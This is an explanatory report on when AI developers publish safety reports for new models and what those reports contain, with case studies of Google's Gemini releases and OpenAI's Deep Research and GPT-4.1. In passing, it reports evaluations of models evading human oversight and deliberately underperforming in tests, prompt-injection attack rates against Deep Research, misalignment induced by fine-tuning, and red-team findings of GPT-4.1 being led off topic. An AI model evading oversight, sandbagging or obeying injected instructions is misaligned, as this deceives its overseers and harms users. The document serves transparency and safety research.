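# Safety Reports for New AI Models: When They Are Published, What They Contain, and How Fast Releases Squeeze Testing

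## What a safety report is and what companies promised to publish

In a safety report, the developer of an AI model describes the model's risks, the tests it ran to measure them and the safeguards it added. Most developers call it a model card or a system card. Anyone can try a released model, but outsiders cannot see how it behaved during training or what the developer found in its own tests. For most models, the safety report is the main public record of what the developer knew at release.

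Model cards were originally much shorter than they are now. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a one- to two-page record to each machine learning model they release. They had single-purpose models in mind, and their two sample cards describe a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. The template has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (such as the age or skin type of the people in a photograph), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The main concern was bias. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, but only after companies had put the systems into use.

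The "model details" section lists the model's date and version so that users can tell which version has a known fault. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format, they included an exception for trade secrets, writing that this section does not require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques.

The original model card's template, built around smile detection, has no obvious place to report whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a newer format, criticizes the card for having a heading for ethics but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, now put that material in system cards, which cover both the model and the product around it, including filters and the tools the model can use. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues,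 2025) traces the idea to a Meta paper on "system-level transparency", which attributed risk to how data, model and product interact.

Companies don't use a common format for these documents, and a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. In a 2025 look across the industry, Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that Google mostly used the name "model card", Microsoft published "Transparency Notes", and many of Meta's 22 system cards explained how Facebook and Instagram rank posts.

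A safety framework, unlike a safety report, is a company's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model shows them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests advanced models, lists twelve companies with a published framework. Nine use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

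The framework stays the same from one launch to the next (until the company revises it), and the safety report applies it to a particular model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, rates all three models in the family High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and none of them High for the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI does not publish the internal reports behind such a card. Its staff compile a Capabilities Report with the test results and, where safeguards are needed, a Safeguards Report, and both go to an internal panel that advises the company's leadership on whether to launch.

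### From training to general release

While training a language model, a company saves copies of it at intervals, called checkpoints. Checkpoints of the same model can differ considerably in what they can do and how readily they refuse harmful requests, and the company may test several of them. To learn the worst the model could do, testers try to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. OpenAI describes doing this with a copy that hardly ever refuses, the strongest settings and the best available tools. It still treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people may find better methods later.

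Next the company's own staff start to use Heron, perhaps to write code. This is called internal deployment, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. A company could publish a report at this point. OpenAI's framework covers agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that only its staff can use, if they are a substantial step up in capability. But that coverage concerns testing and safeguards, not publication of the results.

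Outside testers include organisations such as METR and red-teamers, people whom the company asks to attack the model and find its failures. According to OpenAI's contribution to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, red-teamers had several months with snapshots of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at different stages of training and with safeguards at different degrees of readiness. That is a generous amount of time, but some of their findings concerned versions that were never released. OpenAI reports the findings of third-party evaluators in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

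Heron now goes out to customers, often first as a preview, which may be open only to some of them, and then as a general release. A company can publish a report at either step or both. OpenAI issued a card with the GPT-5.6 preview and promised an updated one for general availability, and the card of July 9, 2026 has a change log. Because OpenAI keeps changing its models after launch, the same model name can refer to different versions. In the preview card, OpenAI cautioned that its comparison figures for older models came from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

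### When the clock starts

Reporting lag is the number of days from first public access to publication of the safety report. First public access is the first day anyone outside the company and its chosen testers can use the model, whatever the company calls the release.

Suppose the company opens Heron to paying subscribers as a "preview" on March 3, drops the label and opens the model to everybody on April 14, and publishes a safety report on April 16. The reporting lag is 44 days, counted from March 3. The company could correctly say that it published the report two days after the general release, but by then subscribers have been using Heron for real work for six weeks without one. Calling the release a preview does not change what the model can do for them, or for someone with bad intentions.

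A preview limited to thirty business customers is a borderline case, because they could be considered testers or users. It is sensible to classify them by what they do with the model, so a firm that runs its own business on it counts as a user.

Suppose the company instead publishes a full report on March 3, the day of the preview. On April 14 it replaces the model with a later checkpoint that has better coding skills, and says nothing more about safety. The lag is zero and the report may be excellent, but it describes a model that customers no longer have.

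For any release, readers can check whether the company published a report, when it did so, what the report covers, and whether it describes the version people are using. Checking the timing requires the model's release date and the report's publication date. A change log helps because companies can edit a web page after publishing it. Comparing the report with the company's own framework shows whether it omits a category of risk. Checking the version requires the name or date of the checkpoint the testers used, which Mitchell and colleagues also wanted on the model card.

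None of the four answers shows how long the company tested the model. A company may test for months and then take a long time to write the report, while a report published on launch day may be based on one rushed week of testing.

### Why the date matters, and the case for holding back

Someone choosing a model for a hospital or a bank needs to see its known weaknesses before building on it, because a warning is harder to act on after six weeks of work. Outside researchers can't check a company's claims until they have them, and without a report they have to rediscover faults that the developer may already have recorded. Governments can also use these reports. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper written partly at Google DeepMind, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write that a report on new cyber or biological abilities, for example, would let national security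 experts propose further tests or other measures. They also expect that a duty to report test results would discourage developers from speeding up at the expense of safety.

They take no position on when developers should report, or on whether governments should be told at a different time from everyone else. They say developers might report a set number of days before or after deployment, or when a model reaches some level of capability, which is harder to define.

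Kolt and colleagues explain why a developer might hesitate to disclose this information. Competitors could learn from a description of a new model, and an account of its failures can damage the developer's reputation or serve as evidence in a lawsuit. A company that must disclose every test result may decide to run fewer hard tests. Malicious actors could use details about dangerous abilities. Documentation takes staff and money, and no firm wants to spend them while its rivals disclose nothing. To address much of this, Kolt and colleagues propose giving commercially sensitive training details only to governments, while sharing the findings on risk with other developers and independent experts as well.

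These are serious objections to publishing everything, but much weaker reasons for publishing late. Delay doesn't make a recipe for misuse less dangerous, so the remedy is to leave it out of the report, and the same goes for a trade secret. The staff time needed to write a report is the strongest reason for delay, because the people who write it are often the people who ran the tests. An unfixed flaw is also a fair reason to wait, though it may also be a reason to delay the launch.

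### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the sixth, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the company's safety evaluations, significant limits on performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies should include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

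The list of contents is fairly full, but it is less clear which models it applies to. "Within scope" refers to a clause near the top of the document that limits the commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* highlights this explicit focus on frontier models. Read literally, the clause exempts a model that only equals the best one on the market, along with every smaller and cheaper version. The document provides no way to measure "overall more powerful" or "significant". It is also unclear whether Heron's preview for paying subscribers would count as a "public release".

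The commitment has no deadline either. The preamble comes closest, describing a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", and the next sentence explains that this means testing them and making the results public. A strict reader could apply "before" to publication too. But the numbered commitment contains no such word, so a company that published its report a year after launch could claim to have kept it.

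*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House redefined the models in scope as those more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Apple signed in July 2024. If a firm trails the leaders, its new flagship needs a report under the September 2023 wording but not under the July 2023 wording. A cheaper model below the flagship needs no report under either wording.

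Wang and colleagues criticise the commitments as vague and point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor them. To score sixteen companies, they had to turn the text into yes-or-no items. The average score across all eight commitments was 53%. They drew seven items from the commitment on public reporting, including capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and adversarial testing. None of the seven covers timing, because the commitment sets no date, so a company could publish every report months after a model's release and still get full marks.

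### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Companies from more parts of the world signed the next promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included all seven original White House signatories (Inflection signed as Inflection AI), as well as xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai.

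This time there was a deadline, but it applied to frameworks. In the AGORA archive's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories undertake to publish a safety framework on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in early 2025. According to METR's list, ten of the original sixteen signatories had one by December 2025. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai were missing from the list.

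The Seoul text is less detailed about individual models than the White House text. The companies affirm their commitment to a long list of current best practices, one of which is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The Seoul text omits the White House text's phrase about all new significant releases and its list of what a report should contain. The companies promise to assess risks before they deploy a model, but their promise to publish the findings has no deadline.

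A later paragraph commits the signatories to being publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments, unless doing so would be dangerous or would reveal trade secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share whatever they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". This is close to the tiered disclosure that Kolt and colleagues recommend. The commitment's weakness is that each company weighs the benefit to society against its own secrets, and no outsider reviews the result.

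The Seoul wording is wider in one respect than the White House text of July 2023, because it also covers models that only match the most advanced ones. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

### What the companies' own frameworks add

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve policies the companies wrote. They range from capability thresholds to conditions for halting development, and they include the timing and frequency of tests, which nine of the twelve policies cover, but not a date for publishing the results. The nearest element is accountability, which concerns internal and external oversight.

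OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) is more precise about testing than about publication. It requires automated evaluations "prior to deployment" for every covered model, including every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any incremental update with an unexpectedly large jump in capability. OpenAI promises to release information about its results "for major deployments". This information will cover the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations in each category of risk that OpenAI tracks, and its reasons for deploying. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety.

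"Major" is not defined, so a company can decide that a model is important enough to test but not important enough to report on. There is also no date for the disclosure. Under OpenAI's own procedure, the test results are written down in the Capabilities Report before launch, so a lack of written findings is unlikely to explain a public report that comes out weeks later. The remaining work is editing the findings, deciding what to cut and getting approval, all of which a company can schedule.

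Anthropic has proposed minimum transparency rules that would require an AI company, among other things, to publish its framework on its website and to confirm separately, before deploying a frontier model, that it had put the framework into effect. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on model reporting and explains how the company's practices align with California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice. The California law ties a public report to the deployment of a new frontier model, which none of the voluntary promises had done.

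## Google's Gemini models: reports that came after release or relied on earlier ones

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That report contained no results on dangerous capabilities. Google had signed several promises about this kind of reporting, and in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused its AI division, Google DeepMind, of breaking them. Google's reports on later Gemini models have mostly been prompt, but some cover much more than others.

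### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March to June 2025

Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), a software vendor's security assessment, gives the launch date as March 25. People could use the model through Google AI Studio, a site for developers, and Gemini Advanced, a paid subscription. Google's identifier for this version, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, is consistent with that date. The "exp" stands for experimental, but the reporting lag still starts on March 25 because access was not limited to testers Google had picked.

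Google published no system card with the launch. Its announcement did not mention safety, according to *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer. On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release, and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The report had still not appeared by April 9, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

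The first model card is dated April 16. By then Google had changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview", but the benchmark scores in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came from the experimental version of March 25. The card lists several kinds of safety testing, including automated tests during training, attacks by human red-teamers, and evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks. It gives figures for only some of the automated tests, and only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text prompts, for example, 2.5 Pro's rate of breaking content rules was 3.6 percentage points lower. The card doesn't give the older model's rate, so readers can't work out how often 2.5 Pro breaks the rules.

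Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". The model card has no findings from the human red-teaming and no results on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Two days later, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported that outside experts thought the card lacked detail.

In the April card, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Google dropped that promise from the introduction to the May 9 edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and wrote instead that it might add updated evaluations to the card itself. It did add them, and by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers' reports, the card had grown to 17 pages, about half of them on severe risks.

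The additions described how Google had tested the model on three public benchmarks about biology and weapons of mass destruction and asked experts to judge its answers to open-ended questions. Google had also run dozens of hacking challenges and a set of AI research tasks. Five more tests measured whether the model could get around human oversight, and seven measured how well it could reason about itself and its surroundings. The Future of Life Institute rated the level of detail on AI research and deception as high, but noted that the deception tests covered what the model could do, not what it was inclined to do.

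The longer technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), was online by June 18. Counting from March 25, the first card took 22 days to appear and the technical report took up to 85.

Counting from the general release, Google's first report was early, although subscribers had gone three weeks without one. The May 9 card still had "preview" in its title, while a footnote in the June 27 edition, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card*, describes the model as generally available. The first card therefore preceded the general release by at least 23 days, and the technical report came at most 40 days after the release.

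### The "experimental release" defence

Google publishes a report only after it stops labelling a model "experimental", according to Cryptocap's *Google’s AI safety promises under scrutiny after Gemini report*, a second-hand account that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Google also maintained that it had tested the model before launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

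There is a reasonable case for treating experimental models differently when the experiment is small. They may last only a few weeks, and a report could soon describe a model that nobody uses. But Google offered 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers from the first day, and by mid-April it was making the model widely available to American college students.

The rule also has no time limit, so a company that follows it can avoid publishing a report altogether by never dropping the "experimental" label. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page includes cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released only as an experimental model.

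The claim about testing is harder to judge. In the April card, Google lists the two kinds of evaluation named in the April 2 statement separately from the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations, which cover the most severe risks. Google wrote in the card that it held "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" before release, but did not specify which ones. So neither document shows that Google had finished its dangerous-capability tests by March 25.

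Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for the missing results. Either Google had not finished testing when it released the model, and still had not by mid-April, or it had finished and was withholding the results until general release. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct. If Google had finished, its defence on testing holds up, but the delay in reporting is harder to excuse because the results already existed.

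Besides the White House and Seoul commitments, Google had agreed in October 2023 to follow a G7 code of conduct. Nolan and Kahn thought 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough to fall under the White House commitment. Google would have had difficulty disputing this, because it had advertised that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". The 22-day lag did not violate the wording of the White House or Seoul commitments, since neither sets a deadline.

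Google's defence is weaker on content. The White House text calls for the results of adversarial testing, and the April card has none. Signatories could leave out dangerous-capability results if publishing them would be irresponsible, but Google later published such results for the same model, so that exception is hard to rely on.

Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro conflicts most clearly with a pledge made in Seoul to explain how outside bodies, such as governments, are involved in assessing a model's risks. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI safety institute for testing. When Fortune asked in April 2025 whether the British or American institute had tested 2.5 Pro, the spokesperson gave a statement that did not answer the question, and Google mentioned neither institute in the April model card. A yes or no seems unlikely to have revealed a trade secret.

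### The British lawmakers' letter

PauseAI, a campaign group, published the lawmakers' open letter in August 2025. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They also objected that the model card was "minimal" and lacked substantive detail on external evaluations, and that Google refused to confirm whether government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute (the renamed safety institute) had taken part in testing.

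They asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible;
- commit to a set timeline for publishing safety evaluations of every future release;
- name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with exact testing dates.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that the UK institute and other outside testers check the company's models for safety, and that they had done so for Gemini 2.5 too. Google went further than in its April statement by naming a government tester, but the quoted reply gives no testing dates or findings and does not identify the other testers.

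Parts of the letter were out of date. "Minimal" fairly describes the April card, but by August Google had published the 17-page version and the technical report. Nolan writes that the longer report came months after the "full version" of the model, which is true only if you count from the experimental release in March. The complaint about outside testing was less outdated, since the Future of Life Institute found only half a page on external evaluations in the longer card.

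The lawmakers' first two demands weaken their accusation about timing, because the lawmakers are in effect asking for rules that the Seoul text lacks. They make a good case that Google broke the spirit of the promise, but Google could answer that it kept to the wording.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the report that 3.1 Pro borrows

Google released its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 and lists the model card's date as November 18. A separate document on severe risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), came out the same month. It covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it includes more essential information than earlier cards, such as details of the training data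 and distribution.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI safety reports at length, complained that Google did not name its external testers. He argued that known testers should be able to confirm the basic facts at release, even if their own careful reports took longer.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google instead relied on earlier documents. The model builds on 3 Pro, and much of its nine-page card, dated February 19, 2026, refers readers to the 3 Pro card, including for training data, known limitations, safety policies and mitigations. For more detail on the severe-risk tests, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) links to the 3 Pro framework report, which was then three months old.

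Google did test Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its framework sets capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", and a lower alert threshold for each. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. It calls the gap between the two thresholds a safety buffer. Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so Google could no longer rely on the buffer there and ran additional tests on 3.1 Pro. It reported that the new model was below the critical level in every category.

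The card tabulates these results, and some differ considerably from those for 3 Pro. On a set of AI research tasks scored against human performance, 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for 3 Pro. In one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution ran in 94. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently.

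Google explains its cyber result in much less detail. It wrote that 3.1 Pro was more capable than 3 Pro and had reached the alert threshold, but not the critical level. The card has no score that would let an outsider judge how close the model came to the critical level. The 3 Pro report describes how Google runs its tests but has no results for 3.1 Pro, so readers cannot check Google's conclusion about the newer model.

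In the 3.1 Pro card, Google does not identify the checkpoint it tested for severe risks or say whether it changed the model between those tests and release. The much-criticised April 2025 card included an identifier for the version behind its benchmark scores.

Relying on an earlier model's report fits the policy Google described to Fortune in April 2025, which was to publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried at the time that Google might stop publishing separate results for specialised versions, which can behave quite differently from the model they come from. Google did better than he feared with 3.1 Pro, because the model card has results for the new model. But 3.1 Pro did not get its own framework report, as 3 Pro had.

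### The Flash models and the claim about Gemini 3.5

Google's next releases were Flash models, which are cheaper and faster than the Pro line. The card dates below come from Google DeepMind's list, which shows when the company last published or updated each card, so the first version may be older. For example, the listed date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is June 27, 2025, ten weeks after the first card.

| Model | Date on Google's list | Separate report on severe risks |
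|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | No; the card links to the 3 Pro report |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | None listed by July 29, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21, 2026 | None listed by July 29, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | Yes |

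Google published a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, so the model did have a safety report. But on July 29, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, where the company directs readers to its full evaluation results, listed a framework report only for Gemini 3 Pro. A claim from that month that Gemini 3.5 had no comparable report therefore seems correct if "comparable" means a separate document like the one for 3 Pro, though Google might have linked such a report from the card without adding it to that page.

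The claim can't be checked against Gemini 3.5 Pro because Google never released it. Chief executive Sundar Pichai had promised it for June 2026, but in September the company said it no longer planned to release the model, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

Google gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from its cheaper line, its own framework report. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), reports that some expert red-teamers got accurate, usable information for every stage of both weapons scenarios tested. Google decided that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details. Outsiders need more than a table entry to assess that judgement call.

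Even so, Google still refers readers of the 3.7 Flash card to the 3.6 Flash card for the training data, safety policies and approach to evaluation.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its next flagship model on September 30, 2026, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), which described it as "rolling out soon". Trusted cybersecurity defenders in Google's Fairwind Program got access immediately, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google said it was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Developers, businesses and paying subscribers got access on October 13, the date on the model card. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, set out Google's approach to the model's safety and security.

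The reporting lag is zero if the Fairwind members were testers, and up to 13 days if they were users. Google spoke of gathering feedback from early testers while it adjusted the safeguards, which supports counting them as testers. There is also some support for counting them as users, because the program is meant to give vetted defenders a working tool. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes the members as governments and partners that need Google's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. They receive a version without the usual cyber guardrails, according to CNA. A short wait for a public report matters less for a few vetted organisations, which Google can brief privately, than it did for the subscribers who used 2.5 Pro.

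Google published far longer documents for Argon than for any earlier Gemini model discussed here, with a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. It also covers how well the safeguards resist attack, whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests, and how far Google has automated its own AI research. Google found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI was taking over some parts of it.

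Google's conclusions were also less reassuring than before. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It reached a similar conclusion about the threshold for abilities that could help a model evade human oversight.

thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length of the report but found it frustrating to use. He often had no way to tell what a score meant, and Google kept its account of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. He also accused it of choosing its comparisons. For some measures Google set Argon against Gemini 3.8 Flash and for others against 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them).

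### Whether Google's reporting has improved

Google's timing has improved a great deal. For the 2026 models with known rollout dates, the cards were ready by the time the models were widely available. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* reports that 3.7 Flash joined the menu in Google's AI search on August 14, one day after the date on its card. For 3.8 Flash and Argon, the two dates are the same. Google may have edited these cards before the dates on its list, in which case the first versions were even earlier. Some developers may have had a Flash model before it reached Search, so its card could have come a few days after the model's first release.

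The content has improved less steadily. The first card for 2.5 Pro had no results on severe risks, while the 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash cards each have a table of them. Only some models also get a full report of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most advanced model when it came out, did not get one, but 3.7 Flash, from the cheaper line, did. A developer planning to build on the next Gemini model can reasonably expect a card on release day, but can't yet be sure of a full account of the testing.

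## OpenAI's Deep Research and GPT-4.1: a late report and a missing one

Like Google, OpenAI had gaps in its reporting in early 2025. It published the system card for Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that browses the web and writes long reports, 23 days after subscribers could first use it. In April it released GPT-4.1, a family of models for software developers, without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". That reasoning still matters because OpenAI now sells many updates, cheaper versions and stronger settings of models it has already reported on.

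### Deep Research

*Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) announced Deep Research on February 2, 2025. ChatGPT Pro subscribers could run up to 100 queries a month starting that day, or starting February 5 in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Pro cost $200 a month, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted. OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on February 25, the day it opened the tool to the $20 Plus plan. The system card came out 23 days after the tool was first released.

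On February 3, OpenAI added a note to the announcement saying it had tested the model behind Deep Research, an early version of the unreleased o3, and rated it Medium risk, the highest rating at which its framework then allowed a launch. It also promised to publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users", and it did. But like Google's rule about experimental models, this promise would never have required a card if OpenAI had kept Deep Research exclusive to Pro users.

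OpenAI called the Pro launch a "limited release", and the price and query cap did limit use. But anyone willing to pay could join, so these were ordinary users rather than selected testers.

OpenAI's late report contained some useful information that users had lacked for 23 days. Deep Research reads web pages, which can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the model, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI tested such attacks before and after adding protections. In the most successful attack, which used images, the model obeyed in 5 of 27 attempts before the protections and 1 of 38 afterwards. OpenAI warned that real attacks would sometimes be more advanced than its tests. One outside red-teamer had also used the tool to find the social media and communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

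According to the card, OpenAI completed its main safety tests before the Pro launch, then used the time before the wider release to probe selected risks further. So the delay is not evidence that OpenAI launched the model untested. Still, OpenAI had its risk rating by February 3. It could have published the results behind that rating then and added the later work to the card when it was ready.

### Why GPT-4.1 had no card

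OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). It came in three versions, the full model and the smaller mini and nano, and at first only developers could use them, through OpenAI's programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* claimed that the models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". On SWE-bench Verified, then a standard test of fixing bugs in real software, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%, 21.4 percentage points above GPT-4o.

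An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. When a reporter asked about the policy behind this, OpenAI pointed to two documents, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The first was a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would prioritise safety testing only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", wording also used in the White House commitments. The second was its Preparedness Framework, which focuses on any deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address.

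These texts, together with the framework's promise to publish results for "major deployments", show roughly how a release is judged too minor for a report. Staff compare the new model with the thresholds. If it has no plausible chance of crossing one, or if the company has already built safeguards for that danger, they don't need a new Safeguards Report. The company then decides whether the launch is "major".

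Taken literally, OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 was reasonable, since two days later the company launched o3, a stronger model, and o4-mini with a full system card. But its explanation does not fit well with its handling of GPT-4.5. It published a card for that model in February 2025, although OpenAI (2025) reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. As The Decoder reported, OpenAI then announced that it would retire the GPT-4.5 preview in July and encouraged developers to move to GPT-4.1, which had no safety report.

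The dates are also a problem, because the version of the framework OpenAI cited came out on April 15 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), the day after GPT-4.1. OpenAI described the o3 launch as the first under that version. It may have been working from a draft, but the public could not have known the rule when GPT-4.1 appeared.

Miranda Bogen, who works on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of recent, powerful models. She had also criticised OpenAI that month over reports of shortened testing.

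### What outsiders found in GPT-4.1

SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, tested GPT-4.1 within weeks of its release. It set up a financial-adviser chatbot with 11 security directives against failures such as leaking data or producing harmful content. It reused the instructions from its earlier tests of GPT-4o and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. CyberScoop reported that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

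The comparison favoured the older model, because SplxAI had first used those instructions with GPT-4o. OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions. When the researchers added OpenAI's recommendations to the existing instructions, the problems remained and some error rates rose. They got better results by starting again from OpenAI's guidance, but the new instructions took four to five hours to write and ran to nearly 1,400 words. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, found GPT-4.1 good at specific tasks and said the hard part was spelling out everything it must not do.

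SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such faults, and a threefold difference on one simulated chatbot doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 fails elsewhere. But the test realistically kept the old instructions unchanged when switching to the new model, as many businesses would have done, and a short warning from OpenAI could have saved them trouble.

A group led by the AI researcher Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code. The model then gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, such as gender roles, at a higher rate than GPT-4o, according to *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*. Few customers would fine-tune the model this way on purpose, so the finding concerns its weaknesses under unusual training more than its everyday behaviour.

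OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 and its mini version to ChatGPT, which gave them a far larger audience than developers alone. VentureBeat told businesses they would appreciate GPT-4.1's robustness against most failures caused by users. That claim is hard to reconcile with SplxAI's result, and buyers had no system card to help resolve the discrepancy.

OpenAI later opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with its own test scores for its models. The measures include factual errors and how a model ranks instructions from different sources, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The ranking is directly relevant to SplxAI's complaint, because a chatbot that puts a user's request above its operator's rules is easy to lead off topic.

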